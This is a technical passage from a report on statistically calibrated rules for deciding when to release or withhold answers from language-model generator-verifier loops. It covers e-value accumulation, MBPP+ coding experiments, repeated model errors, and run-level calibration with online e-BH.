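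The same argument shows how strict the assumption is at the top of the scale. A new score gets a p-value of 1/101 only if it exceeds every score in the pool. No stored score is that high, so dominance requires that this never happens on an infeasible task. Unit tests can easily meet this requirement, because once the pool contains a wrong program that passes every visible test, no candidate can score higher. With a reward model or a judge that gives finely graded scores, a long enough series of wrong candidates will probably produce a score above the whole pool.

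### What right candidates must supply

A rule that always abstains would also satisfy the guarantee. To be useful, the rule must release answers on feasible tasks, and Cho and Sun work out how much evidence this takes. They define the calibrated gain of an attempt as

Z_t = log f(p_t) − log f(1),

which measures how much better the attempt did than the worst possible p-value, 1. For the bet above, Z_t is 0.7 · log(1/p_t), using natural logarithms, up to a maximum of 2.30. A p-value of 0.15 gives a gain of 1.33.

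Since log f(1) is −0.90, every attempt costs 0.90, and its gain offsets some or all of that cost. After T attempts, the running total is at or above the threshold exactly when the gains add up to at least

A = log(1/α) − T · log f(1).

For α = 0.10 and ten attempts, A is 2.30 + 9.02 = 11.32, or 1.13 per attempt. If all ten p-values were equal, they would have to be just under 0.20. Over longer runs, the requirement per attempt falls towards 0.90 because the fixed 2.30 is spread over more attempts.

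On average, right candidates contribute a gain of r · z per attempt, where r is the chance that the candidate is right and z is the average gain when it is. A better generator raises r, while a better verifier raises z by giving right candidates scores that few hard negatives match. Raising r can substitute for raising z only up to a point, because r can't exceed 1. If 15% of the pool has a perfect score, z can't exceed about 1.33, however good the generator becomes.

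Let B be a lower bound on the sum of r · z over T attempts that holds for every course the run might take on a feasible task. If B is greater than A, the theorem states that

P(release within T attempts | F = 1) ≥ 1 − exp(−2(B − A)² / (T · Z_max²)),

where Z_max is the largest possible gain in one attempt. The proof compares the actual gains with their expected values. Each gain lies between 0 and Z_max, so a standard inequality for sums of bounded steps limits the chance that their total falls short by B − A or more.

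This bound is very weak for short runs. Suppose the candidate is right 90% of the time and right candidates have a p-value of 0.15. Ten attempts then supply an average gain of 11.95, which exceeds A by 0.63, and the theorem guarantees only a 1.5% chance of release. If attempts are independent and wrong candidates add no gain, the true chance is 79%. The guaranteed chance rises to 69% for 50 attempts and 94% for 100. For the theorem to guarantee a 90% chance within ten attempts, every candidate would have to be right and have a p-value of about 0.065.

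In Cho and Sun's coding experiment, correct candidates contributed an average total of 11.23 over ten attempts, just short of the 11.32 required, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply, even though the rule released answers on most feasible tasks. Developers can use the theorem to identify what to improve, but to know how often the rule will release an answer, they need to measure it.

### When feasible and infeasible tasks look alike

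No choice of pool or betting function can help if feasible and infeasible tasks produce the same kinds of records. Cho and Sun express this limit with the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let TV be this distance between the records of feasible and infeasible tasks, where a record includes the task, the candidates, their scores and the pool. Then every release rule satisfies

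P(release | F = 1) ≤ P(release | F = 0) + TV.

The bound holds because the rule decides from the record alone. Release is therefore an event in the record, and its probabilities on feasible and infeasible tasks can't differ by more than TV. A rule that releases an answer on 90% of feasible tasks and at most 5% of infeasible ones is possible only if TV is at least 0.85.

In a simple case, the release rule uses only whether each candidate passes. If candidates pass 90% of the time on feasible tasks and 20% of the time on infeasible ones, the distance after one attempt is 0.70, so a rule with 5% false releases can release answers on at most 75% of feasible tasks. Two independent attempts raise the distance to 0.77, and three raise it to 0.87. If the generator instead submits the same program three times, the distance stays at 0.70.

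The limit for the full record is higher than the limit for the scores alone. Cho and Sun's rule ignores the text of the candidates, so a rule that uses the text could do better, for example by detecting that ten high-scoring programs share the same faulty logic.

### The error rate among released answers

The guarantee covers only part of the selective risk, the share of released answers that are wrong. Let h be the share of tasks that are infeasible, β the chance of release on a feasible task, and q the share of answers released on feasible tasks that are wrong. Cho and Sun prove that the overall error rate among released answers is at most

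q + (1 − q) · hα / (hα + (1 − h)β).

The fraction on the right is the largest possible share of releases that come from infeasible tasks. For example, suppose 300 of 1,000 tasks are infeasible, with α = 0.10 and β = 0.8. On average, the rule releases at most 30 answers on the infeasible tasks, all wrong, and 560 on the feasible ones. If all 560 are right, the error rate is at most 30/590, or 5.1%. If 800 of the 1,000 tasks are infeasible, the same rule releases up to 80 wrong answers on those tasks and 160 answers on the feasible ones, and the limit rises to 33%.

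The rule doesn't control q. If 10% of the 560 answers on feasible tasks are wrong, that adds 56 errors and raises the limit from 5.1% to 14.6%. Lowering α doesn't remove these errors, because they occur on tasks where the null hypothesis is false and the rule is meant to release an answer.

Such errors can arise because evidence accumulates over the whole run, but the rule releases a single candidate. Suppose the generator writes three correct programs with perfect scores, and the pool is the top 100 from earlier. The total reaches 7.04. The fourth program is wrong and fails one visible test, but only 14 stored scores are at least as high as its own, so its p-value is 0.149. This multiplies the total by 1.54, taking it past 10, so the rule releases the fourth program. Releasing the highest-scoring program so far would avoid this mistake. The guarantee for infeasible tasks would still hold,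 since every release on those tasks already counts as false.

Tasks that the generator solves only occasionally are a more serious problem. In their experiment, Cho and Sun count a task as feasible if at least one of ten candidates is right. The other nine may be wrong and still score well, and the guarantee does not limit how often the rule releases one of them. Moving these tasks into the infeasible group would bring them under the guarantee, but the dominance assumption would then have to hold for them too. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) covers wrong releases on these tasks by testing the null hypothesis that the individual candidate is wrong. It relies on independent past runs with known labels instead of dominance.

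### When calibration drifts

Dominance may hold approximately at first but weaken during a run. *Contextual Drag* suggests one reason, and *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a related effect in long tasks. Models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, and accuracy fell further as the researchers put more errors into the record. Such changes could alter wrong candidates' scores in ways the pool doesn't reflect.

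Cho and Sun bound the damage. Take a distribution of p-values for which the bet is fair, and suppose that on infeasible tasks the actual distribution at each attempt is within a total variation distance ε of it, whatever the history. The chance of a false release within T attempts is then at most

α(1 + Mε)^T.

Here M is the largest e-value one attempt can produce (4.06 in the example), not the cap of 10 inside the betting function. Moving a share ε of the probability to the most favorable p-values raises a bet's average payoff per dollar from at most 1 to at most 1 + Mε. Dividing the running total after t attempts by (1 + Mε)^t therefore produces an e-process again, and Ville's inequality gives the bound.

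Cho and Sun illustrate the bound with M = 1, where the inflation is only (1 + ε)^T. But if no attempt can multiply the total by more than 1, the total can never rise above its starting value, and the rule never releases anything. For ε = 0.05, T = 10 and α = 0.10, the bound is 0.16 with M = 1 and 0.63 when the largest e-value is 4.06. The table gives the bound for other amounts of drift, with α = 0.10 throughout.

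| Drift per attempt, ε | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.63 | above 1 |

These are worst cases because the bound assumes that all the drift favors release at every attempt. In practice, some of it may lower the scores of wrong candidates. To protect against the worst case with ε = 0.05 over ten attempts, a developer could raise the threshold from 10 to about 63. With the pool of the top 100, release would then require seven perfect scores in a row instead of four.

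Raising the threshold can't make up for a generator that repeats the same convincing mistake. In the earlier example, one perfect score on an infeasible task made the next one certain, but the pool gave perfect scores a probability of 10%, so ε is about 0.9. With α = 0.10, the bound passes 1 at the second attempt.

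## The release rule tested on coding tasks, and the problem of repeated errors

Cho and Sun tested their rule on MBPP+, a collection of short Python tasks with extended tests. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model from 2024, wrote ten programs in sequence for each task, with the same split of 30 visible and 70 hidden tests as before. Cho and Sun used one group of tasks to build the pool of high-scoring failures, another to check it, and 178 further tasks to produce the results. At least one of the ten programs was right on 148 of these 178 tasks, and they treat the other 30 as infeasible.

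This division is rough, because a generator that solves a task 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts. Some of the 30 tasks may therefore be very hard rather than impossible.

### Four rules compared

Cho and Sun compared their rule with three simpler ones. The one-step threshold uses the same pool and releases the first program whose p-value is at most α. The entropy rule releases a program when the generator's average uncertainty about each next token is no higher than is typical for correct programs. The stability rule releases a program once two successive scores differ by at most one test and the latest is at least 0.8.

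| Rule | α | Releases on 30 unsolved tasks (all wrong) | Releases on 148 solved tasks | Wrong among these | Share of all releases that are wrong | Average release step, solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulating | 0.20 | 1 | 119 | 0 | 0.8% | 4.3 |
| Accumulating | 0.10 | 0 | 114 | 0 | 0% | 6.3 |
| Accumulating | 0.05 | 0 | 110 | 1 | 0.9% | 7.2 |
| One-step | 0.20 | 2 | 147 | 4 | 4.0% | 1.4 |
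| One-step | 0.10 or 0.05 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Entropy | – | 23 | 116 | 14 | 26.6% | 2.0 |
| Stability | – | 7 | 138 | 4 | 7.6% | 2.5 |

The entropy rule does badly because a model can be confident and wrong. The rule released a program on 23 of the 30 tasks where every program was wrong.

At α = 0.20, the one-step threshold released 143 correct programs and 6 wrong ones, while the accumulating rule at α = 0.10 released 114 correct programs and no wrong ones. If a correct release scores 1 point and an abstention scores 0, the accumulating rule scores higher only when a wrong release loses more than about 4.8 points. The accumulating rule also needs four or five times as many attempts. Releasing the first program every time, without a verifier, would have given about 126 correct answers and 52 wrong ones.

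The table shows no false releases in 30 infeasible tasks, but this sample is too small to confirm the 5% limit that α = 0.05 is meant to enforce. Even if the true false-release rate were 9.5%, a sample of 30 would contain no false releases 5% of the time. Confirming the limit would take at least 59 infeasible tasks without a false release. For the same reason, no errors in 114 releases is compatible with an error rate of up to 2.6%.

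### Why a perfect score is weak evidence

The pool holds the scores of 170 wrong programs, 24 of which passed all 30 visible tests. A new program with a perfect score therefore has a p-value of (1 + 24)/(170 + 1), or 0.146, which is the lowest possible because no program can score higher. The one-step threshold releases the first program with a perfect score at α = 0.20, but can never release anything at α = 0.10. Adding more wrong programs to the pool wouldn't help if about 14% of them also passed all 30 tests, because the p-value reflects how often wrong programs pass these tests.

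The accumulating rule avoids this problem by combining moderate evidence from several attempts. Each perfect score, with a p-value of 0.146, multiplies the total by 1.56, so the total reaches 9.2 after five in a row and 14.4 after six. At α = 0.10 the threshold is 10, so the rule can't release an answer before the sixth attempt. The average of 6.3 attempts is close to that minimum.

With fewer visible tests, a perfect score is easier to get by luck, so it is weaker evidence that the answer is correct. At α = 0.10, the rule released an answer on 77% of solved tasks with 30 visible tests. With 20 tests, it released an answer on 65% and needed nine attempts on average, and with ten it released none.

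### A right answer released at the seventh attempt

The table below shows the running total on three tasks that Cho and Sun describe in detail. Mbpp/598 is to check whether a number is an Armstrong number, meaning that it equals the sum of its digits, each raised to the power of the number of digits (153 = 1³ + 5³ + 3³). Mbpp/74 is the pattern-matching task from the beginning of the report. Mbpp/643 is to check whether the letter z occurs inside a word and not only at its edges. The totals continue past the release step to show how they would have grown.

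| Step | Mbpp/598 | Mbpp/74 | Mbpp/643 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 (wrong) | 1.19 (wrong) | 1.56 (right) |
| 2 | 1.48 (right) | 1.40 (wrong) | 1.85 (wrong) |
| 3 | 2.30 (right) | 1.67 (wrong) | 2.19 (wrong) |
| 4 | 3.59 (right) | 1.97 (wrong) | 2.60 (wrong) |
| 5 | 5.60 (right) | 2.34 (wrong) | 4.05 (right) |
| 6 | 8.73 (right) | 2.77 (wrong) | 4.80 (wrong) |
| 7 | 13.6 (right) | 3.29 (wrong) | 7.48 (right) |
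| 8 | 21.2 (right) | 3.89 (wrong) | 8.87 (wrong) |
| 9 | 33.1 (right) | 4.61 (wrong) | 13.8 (right) |
| 10 | 51.6 (right) | 5.47 (wrong) | 21.6 (right) |

On Mbpp/598, the first program was wrong but passed 26 of the 30 visible tests, and the entropy rule released it. The program's p-value of 0.298 reduced the total slightly, to 0.95. Every later program was right and passed all the visible tests, so each one multiplied the total by 1.56. The total passed 10 at step 7, and the release rule released a right answer. The stability rule had released one at step 3.

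The generator had therefore solved the task at step 2 and then repeated itself for five more attempts. This was common. The distribution of the totals implies that in at least half of the 114 releases at α = 0.10, all ten programs were right and had perfect scores. The extra attempts raised the total without improving the answer, since 85% of first programs on the solved tasks were right, compared with 81% of tenth programs.

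### The theorem on release probability

On the solved tasks, the average gain from correct programs was 11.23, just short of the 11.32 that the theorem on release probability requires. The real shortfall is larger, because the theorem requires a lower bound that holds for every course a run might take, and such a bound must be lower than the average.

A flawless generator would fare little better. Suppose all ten programs are right and have perfect scores. Each gains 1.346, the sum is 13.46, and it exceeds the requirement by 2.14. Since the largest gain in one attempt is 2.30, the theorem guarantees a release probability of only

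1 − exp(−2 × 2.14² / (10 × 2.30²)) ≈ 16%.

In fact, the total in such a run always crosses 10 at step 6. The bound is so weak because it allows gains anywhere between 0 and 2.30. A gain of 2.30 requires a score above nearly all of the pool, which these unit tests can't produce. Replacing 2.30 with 1.346, the largest gain they can produce, would raise the guarantee to 40%.

### Wrong programs that add evidence

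In 109 of the 114 releases, the gain from right programs alone was enough to reach the threshold at some point in the run. The other five releases, including Mbpp/643, also depended on gains from wrong programs. In Mbpp/643, right programs scored 1.000 and wrong ones scored 0.967. The wrong programs' score had a p-value of 0.216, low enough that each one multiplied the total by 1.185. By step 9, four right programs had multiplied the total by 5.9, which would have left it well short of the threshold of 10 without the further factor of 2.3 from five wrong programs.

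The total happened to cross the threshold on a correct program. With α = 0.125, the threshold would have been 8, which the total passed at step 8, on a wrong program. Under the guarantee, this would not have been a false release, because the task is feasible. The only wrong answer released at α = 0.05 was also on a feasible task. Releasing the highest-scoring program so far, instead of the current one, would have helped on Mbpp/643, where visible scores separated correct programs from wrong ones.

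### A wrong answer that the step limit held back

Every program for Mbpp/74 was wrong but passed 29 of the 30 visible tests. The entropy rule released the first program, and the stability rule released the second. The accumulating rule ended at 5.47 and released nothing at α = 0.10, so Cho and Sun present the task as an example of safe abstention.

But the total rose at every step. After ten wrong programs, the evidence that the generator could solve the task was more than five times its starting value. If the generator had continued in the same way, the total would have passed 10 at step 14 and 20 at step 18. The limit of ten attempts prevented a false release, but the guarantee is supposed to hold for any number of attempts.

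At α = 0.20 the threshold is 5, and ten attempts are enough to reach it. The accumulating rule made only one false release at that level, at step 10, so it must have been on this task. With a betting exponent of 0.9 instead of 0.7, and the same cap, a score of 0.967 would multiply the total by 1.31, which takes it past 10, the threshold for α = 0.10, at step 9. Cho and Sun report one false release for that setting at α = 0.10, also at step 9. The absence of false releases in the main results therefore depends on a fairly small difference in the betting exponent.

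### How repetition breaks the guarantee

The scores on Mbpp/74 are hard to reconcile with the dominance assumption that the guarantee depends on. In the pool, 36 of the 170 programs (21%) scored 0.967 or more. If the chance of such a score were at most 21% at every step, as the assumption requires, ten in a row would occur on at most about one infeasible task in 5.5 million, but it occurred on one of 30. After the first attempt at Mbpp/74, the next score was nearly certain, yet the rule kept treating it as somewhat unlikely.

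Ten attempts that all repeat one program provide only one piece of evidence. If the program's p-value is p and each attempt multiplies the total by f(p), the total after T attempts is f(p)^T, so the rule releases the program when f(p) is at least (1/α)^(1/T). For α = 0.10 and T = 10, this threshold is 1.26, and any p-value up to 0.198 meets it. If the p-values are valid for the first attempt and the generator then repeats itself on every infeasible task, up to 19.8% of those tasks could end in a false release, nearly twice the 10% that the rule is supposed to guarantee. The table gives this limit for other settings.

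| α | 10 attempts | 20 attempts | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 22% | 25% | 28% |
| 0.10 | 20% | 23% | 28% |
| 0.05 | 18% | 22% | 28% |

Under complete repetition, lowering α from 0.20 to 0.05 reduces the limit only from 22% to 18%, although a developer would expect a quarter as many false releases. With enough attempts, the rule will release any repeated program whose p-value is below about 0.28, because each repeat raises the total. The coarse scores in this experiment make the limit for ten attempts somewhat lower. At α = 0.10 and 0.05, the rule releases a program repeated ten times only if its score is perfect, as it is for 14% of the pool.

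The check that Cho and Sun ran on their pool could not detect repeated errors. Ten of the pool's 88 wrong programs, or 11%, had perfect scores, which is below the pool's 14%, so the pool passed. But the count would be the same if those ten were all the programs for a single task, and on that task the rule would have released a wrong answer at the sixth attempt. Cho and Sun don't report how the ten programs were spread over the tasks. To test for repetition, a developer would have to look at whole runs.

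The results with ten visible tests suggest that Mbpp/74 was not an isolated case. In that setting at α = 0.20, the rule never released anything before the tenth attempt, so a release required all ten programs to raise the total. About 9% of the infeasible tasks met that condition with ten wrong programs. That rate is still within the promised limit of 20%, even though the assumption behind the limit failed.

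### How often models repeat a mistake

Ten equal scores probably mean that the generator wrote the same program ten times, though they don't prove it. Experiments on other models make such repetition likely, especially on tasks that a model can't solve. Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, had Qwen3-8B attempt each problem 16 times. Its wrong answers tended to differ from one another on problems that it solved more than five times, but it kept producing the same wrong solution on problems that it never solved. This is the worst pattern for the release rule, which relies on wrong candidates being unpredictable when the task is infeasible.

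Larger models seem to have this problem too. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted the factual questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in its standard response and in 15 further samples. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models, but repeated errors were about as frequent or slightly more so.

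Reasoning before answering makes errors more repetitive still. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing anything else. Each answered every question eight times. If n of the answers to a question are wrong, and n_a of them give the particular wrong answer a, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers agree is

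Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)), summed over the different wrong answers.

For example, if six answers are wrong and four of those are identical, the chance that two wrong answers picked at random match is 12/30, or 40%. On MATH-500, the average for the 8-billion-parameter model was 38% without reasoning and 51% with it. On the harder AIME problems, it rose from 14% to 26%. The chance rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, and in all nine that could be repeated using only problems on which both modes made at least two errors. Reasoning also made errors less frequent, so a stronger generator may leave fewer infeasible tasks but produce the same wrong answer more often on those that remain.

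Programs share mistakes too, although they can differ in more ways than the short answers studied in most of these experiments. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competitive programming problem that GPT-4o solved in 7% of attempts. In another 23%, its programs were all wrong in the same way because they failed to advance a position in a string. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) reports that disagreement between a model's programs reveals two thirds of incorrect generations without false alarms, but misses the other third.

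Errors can repeat even when no attempt influences the next. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) found almost no dependence between attempts once the problem was held fixed. The attempts resemble one another because they share a problem, so clearing the generator's memory between attempts would not prevent the repeated errors.

### Counting only distinct programs

An obvious remedy is to count the evidence from each program only once. Cho and Sun didn't test this, but its effect on their runs is easy to work out.

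The system first has to decide when two programs are the same. In *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, He, Sharma and David (2026) run all the candidates on a shared set of inputs and group those that give identical outputs. Running ten programs on ten inputs took under three seconds per task. The grouping is imperfect because two wrong programs can agree on every sampled input but differ on others.

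If the ten programs for Mbpp/74 all fall into one group, the total stays at 1.19 and the rule never releases anything, however long the run. But correct programs also fall into one group, since most such tasks have only one correct output for each input. On Mbpp/598, the total would stop at 1.48 after the second step. In the many runs where all ten programs were correct, it would stop at 1.56. The remedy would therefore prevent nearly all releases, correct ones as well as false ones. It would even slightly favor wrong programs, because programs can be wrong in many ways and each new way would count as fresh evidence.

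Comparing the programs' text instead of their behaviour would make correct programs count separately when they are written differently, but it would also separate differently written versions of the same mistake. The visible scores don't show which case applies.

A model's programs tend to agree more when they are right, so agreement is some evidence of correctness. He et al. measured how well disagreement predicts failure for GPT-4o-mini on MBPP. About 75% of the time, a task the model failed showed more disagreement than a task it solved, compared with 50% by chance. That is useful evidence, but far weaker than what the release rule assigns to ten perfect scores.

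### Getting new evidence instead

If repeating a program adds nothing, the system can test that program further instead. On Mbpp/74, ten attempts meant 300 test runs but only 30 different tests. Using 30 new tests each time the generator resubmits a program would take the same number of runs and might expose the fault. This is an inference, not an experimental result, but the comparison of 10, 20 and 30 visible tests shows that more tests make each score more informative. The wrong programs in the pool would have to be scored on the same number of tests. The new tests must also not be based on the generator's own misunderstanding, as the study of coding tasks with false premises showed.

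Changing how the generator writes candidates has had mixed results in reducing repeated errors. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) examined models that plan sequences of tool calls and choose a plan by majority vote. With Qwen3.5-9B, a second independent run chose the same wrong plan on 24 of 25 tasks, and a different generation procedure chose it on 14 of 15. With GPT-4o-mini, a different procedure chose the same wrong plan on only 5 of 22 tasks.

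*QuasiMoTTo* (2026) coordinates a model's random choices so that parallel attempts spread out over its possible answers. This takes fewer attempts to find a right answer, but each attempt on its own still follows the model's usual probabilities. If the model makes a particular mistake 90% of the time, about nine attempts in ten will still contain it.

A different model is a more promising source of evidence. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one wrong answer. They then trained a detector that also used a second model's internal state as it read the answer. For Llama-3.1-8B's repeated errors on science questions, the chance that the detector ranked a right answer above a wrong one rose from 79% to 87%. These were short factual questions, and mistakes in code may overlap more between models.

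Dai and colleagues tested a remedy designed for code. Their system samples programs for both the original task and a related one, then checks whether they fit together, for instance whether one undoes the other. If the original task is to turn data into text, the related one might be to recover the data from the text. Correct programs for the two tasks fit together, but a wrong program fits only if the model makes exactly the corresponding mistake in a different algorithm, which is much less likely than making the same mistake twice on the same task.

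They compared this with generated tests, generated specifications and voting, using GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on competitive programming problems. A successful match raised the probability that a program was correct by 16% over the baselines. When the system could also abstain, it was 7% more reliable than the strongest alternative, which answered only if at least half of the sampled programs behaved alike. The system could also pick out correct programs that the model wrote only 7% of the time. This was the case on the string problem, where a majority vote would have to abstain and a vote for the most common behaviour would choose the wrong program.

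The method needs tasks that a model can reverse in this way, and its mathematical justification assumes that the model's errors on the two versions are largely unrelated. Dai and colleagues didn't combine it with a rule that accumulates evidence. A developer could do so by making the match part of the verifier score, but would then need a new pool of hard negatives, made up of wrong programs that had also passed this check.

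## Calibrating on whole past runs to limit wrong acceptances

A developer can guard against repeated mistakes by calibrating on whole runs instead of single attempts. The developer logs every candidate from past runs with its score and correct label, and treats each run as one example. A log of 300 runs with ten attempts each holds 300 examples, not 3,000. The attempts within a run may depend on one another in any way, as long as the runs are independent. If the generator wrote the same wrong program ten times in 30 of the 300 runs, the developer can estimate from the log that this happens about a tenth of the time.

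### Calibrating when to stop sampling

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) was an early use of this idea with language models. Its system returns a set of answers intended to include at least one acceptable answer. It samples answers one at a time, discards any that has too low a quality score or closely resembles an answer already in the set, and stops when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough. Each of these three decisions has its own threshold.

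To choose the thresholds, the developer replays the procedure on calibration prompts and records a failure whenever the final set contains no acceptable answer. Each prompt counts once, however many answers the system sampled for it. Suppose the developer wants a failure rate of at most 10% and tests a setting of the thresholds on 100 prompts. If the setting's true failure rate were above 10%, the chance of four or fewer failures would be at most 2.4%, and the chance of five or fewer at most 5.8%. At a 5% significance level, the setting therefore qualifies only if it has four or fewer failures. A developer who tests many settings must also correct for the number of tests.

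Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, with at most 20 samples per prompt. The average failure rate never exceeded the target. On the trivia questions, stopping rules that used the model's probabilities returned sets that were, on average, less than half the size of those from a rule that took a fixed number of samples.

This guarantee is too weak for releasing a single answer, since a set with four wrong answers and one right one counts as a success. Also, no choice of thresholds can meet a 10% target if the generator fails in all 20 samples on more than 10% of prompts.

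*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor that changes which answers the model gives instead of how many. A second model scores every claim in an answer, and the system multiplies these scores. It then samples only from answers whose product reaches a threshold and an option to abstain, which is always available. Calibration uses 20 answers to each of several hundred prompts to set a threshold that keeps the average error at or below a target. An earlier method, which deletes doubtful claims from finished answers, often left mathematical solutions incomplete. When the new system didn't abstain, its solutions reached the correct final answer more often as the target became stricter.

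Raising the threshold can also increase the error. Suppose three right answers to a prompt score 0.8 and one wrong answer scores 0.9. At a threshold of 0.7, all four pass and a quarter of them are wrong, but at 0.85 only the wrong answer passes. Rules that release single candidates have the same problem.

### A separate null hypothesis for each candidate

Hegazy and colleagues use whole runs to control errors among the candidates that a system accepts. Their null hypothesis at round t is that the candidate from that round is wrong, so accepting a wrong candidate counts as a false acceptance even on a task that the generator can solve. Cho and Sun's null hypothesis is instead about the whole task.

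The evidence at each round is a window of recent scores, such as the current score and the previous one. The method compares this window with windows from the same round of past runs in which that round's candidate was wrong. Matching the rounds matters because scores often rise as the generator adapts to the verifier, so a score that would be unusually high for a wrong candidate at round 1 may be ordinary at round 20.

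The comparison doesn't use the rest of the current run. Unlike Cho and Sun, Hegazy and colleagues don't multiply evidence across attempts, so each e-value only has to average at most 1 over all runs in which that round's candidate is wrong.

### Betting on which window is new

Suppose the log contains m windows from wrong candidates at round t. The method shuffles the new window in among them. A bettor who can't see which of the m + 1 windows is new divides $1 among them and receives m + 1 times the amount placed on the new one. The best strategy is to put more money on windows that look like those of right candidates. The new window may stand out and receive a large stake if its candidate is right, but otherwise it is the same kind of window as the other m.

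Let w(x) be the weight that the bettor gives to window x. The payoff is the index-betting e-value:

E = (m + 1) · w(new) / (w(new) + sum of the weights of the m logged windows).

If the weights of 99 logged windows add up to 60 and a new window has weight 20, the e-value is 100 × 20/80 = 25.

The proof that this is an e-value is short. Let b₁, …, b₍ₘ₊₁₎ be the stakes, which add up to at most $1. If the new candidate is wrong, its window comes from the same distribution as the logged ones, so it is equally likely to be in any of the m + 1 positions. The average payoff is therefore

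Σ (1/(m + 1)) · (m + 1) · bᵢ = Σ bᵢ ≤ 1.

The proof works for any weights that treat the new window and the logged ones alike, so badly chosen weights weaken the evidence but don't invalidate it. Ideally, a window's weight is its likelihood ratio for right against wrong candidates. Hegazy and colleagues prove that these weights give the largest average logarithm of the payoff when the candidate is right.

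In practice, the developer has to estimate this ratio from the log. If the estimate were fitted only to logged windows, those windows would influence it and the new window would not, so the method would treat them differently. Hegazy and colleagues therefore add the new window to the wrong group, and calculate each window's weight from an estimate that leaves out that window.

The main idea goes back at least to *Conformal e-prediction* (2020), which rescales the scores of a new case and its reference cases so that they average at most 1. *Measuring Evidence against Exchangeability and Group Invariance with E-values* (2023) gives the general theory, in which an e-value is valid exactly when its average over all equally likely arrangements of the data is at most 1. *Besag-Clifford e-values for unnormalized testing* (2026) uses the same formula to compare a test statistic with simulated reference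 samples.

Even with perfect weights, using a limited number of logged windows tends to make the e-value smaller than the ideal likelihood ratio. Hegazy and colleagues bound the average gap between the logarithms of the two. When extreme ratios are rare, the bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of windows. Suppose scores follow bell curves and right candidates score 2.5 standard deviations higher on average. With 1,000 windows, the bound is 0.52, so the e-value is typically at least 60% of the ideal ratio. When extreme ratios are more common, the gap can shrink much more slowly.

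### Sharing one error budget among the rounds

Once each round has an e-value, Hegazy and colleagues use a rule called online e-BH to decide which candidates to accept. *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* (Fischer, Xu and Ramdas, 2024) introduced this rule for hypotheses that arrive one at a time. Online e-BH limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accepted candidates that are wrong. A run that accepts nothing counts as having no errors.

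The developer first divides an error budget among the rounds by giving each round t a weight γ_t, with all the weights adding up to at most 1. The rule accepts a group of k candidates if every one of them has an e-value of at least

1/(α · γ_t · k),

and it always accepts the largest group that qualifies. With α = 0.10 and ten rounds of equal weight, γ_t is 0.1 and the requirement is 100/k.

| Candidates accepted together | E-value each one needs |
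|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 |
| 5 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 |

Suppose the candidate at round 2 has an e-value of 60. This is below 100, so the rule doesn't accept it yet. If the candidate at round 4 then has an e-value of 55, both e-values exceed 50 and the rule accepts the two candidates together. The rule can therefore accept an earlier candidate because of later evidence, but it never withdraws an acceptance. Rerunning the ordinary version of the method after every round could also withdraw earlier acceptances.

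The weights can be unequal. Giving half the budget to the first round would lower the requirement for accepting that round's candidate alone to 20, but raise it to 180 for each of the other nine rounds.

To see why the rule works, take a wrong candidate i in an accepted group of size k. It adds 1/k to the share of accepted candidates that are wrong. Because the rule accepted it, E_i is at least 1/(α · γ_i · k), which means that 1/k is at most α · γ_i · E_i. Adding this up over the wrong candidates gives

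share wrong ≤ α · Σ γ_i E_i.

Each E_i averages at most 1 when its candidate is wrong, and the weights add up to at most 1, so the expected share is at most α. This holds however the e-values depend on one another. The right-hand side doesn't depend on which group the rule accepted or when, so the limit applies whenever the system stops, even at the worst moment of the run.

A system that needs only one answer can stop at the first acceptance. If the rule accepts several candidates at once, picking one at random keeps the guarantee, since the chance of picking a wrong candidate equals the share of wrong candidates among those accepted. The guarantee doesn't cover picking the candidate with the highest score.

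### How many past runs the rule needs

The index-betting e-value can't exceed m + 1, where m is the number of wrong candidates logged from the round, because a bettor can at most put the whole dollar on the new window. With α = 0.10 and ten equal rounds, a first candidate accepted on its own needs an e-value of 100, so the log must contain at least 99 wrong candidates from that round. If 30% of that round's candidates are wrong, collecting 99 takes about 330 labelled runs.

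With 99 logged windows, the e-value reaches 100 only if they all have zero weight. With 199, the new window must weigh at least as much as all of them combined, and with 999, at least a ninth as much. More correct candidates in the log improve the estimated weights but do not raise the maximum e-value.

A repeated mistake is much less dangerous here than under Cho and Sun's rule. Suppose that at every round, 9 of the 99 logged wrong candidates have a perfect score, and that only perfect scores have any weight. If the generator submits the same wrong program ten times in a new run and the program gets a perfect score each time, its e-value at each round is 100 × 1/(1 + 9) = 10. At α = 0.05, a group of ten needs e-values of at least 20, so the rule accepts nothing. At α = 0.10, the group needs e-values of at least 10, so the rule accepts all ten programs at the last round. Only about one run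 in ten contains such a program, however, which matches the error rate the developer chose.

### Why a looser rule can make fewer errors

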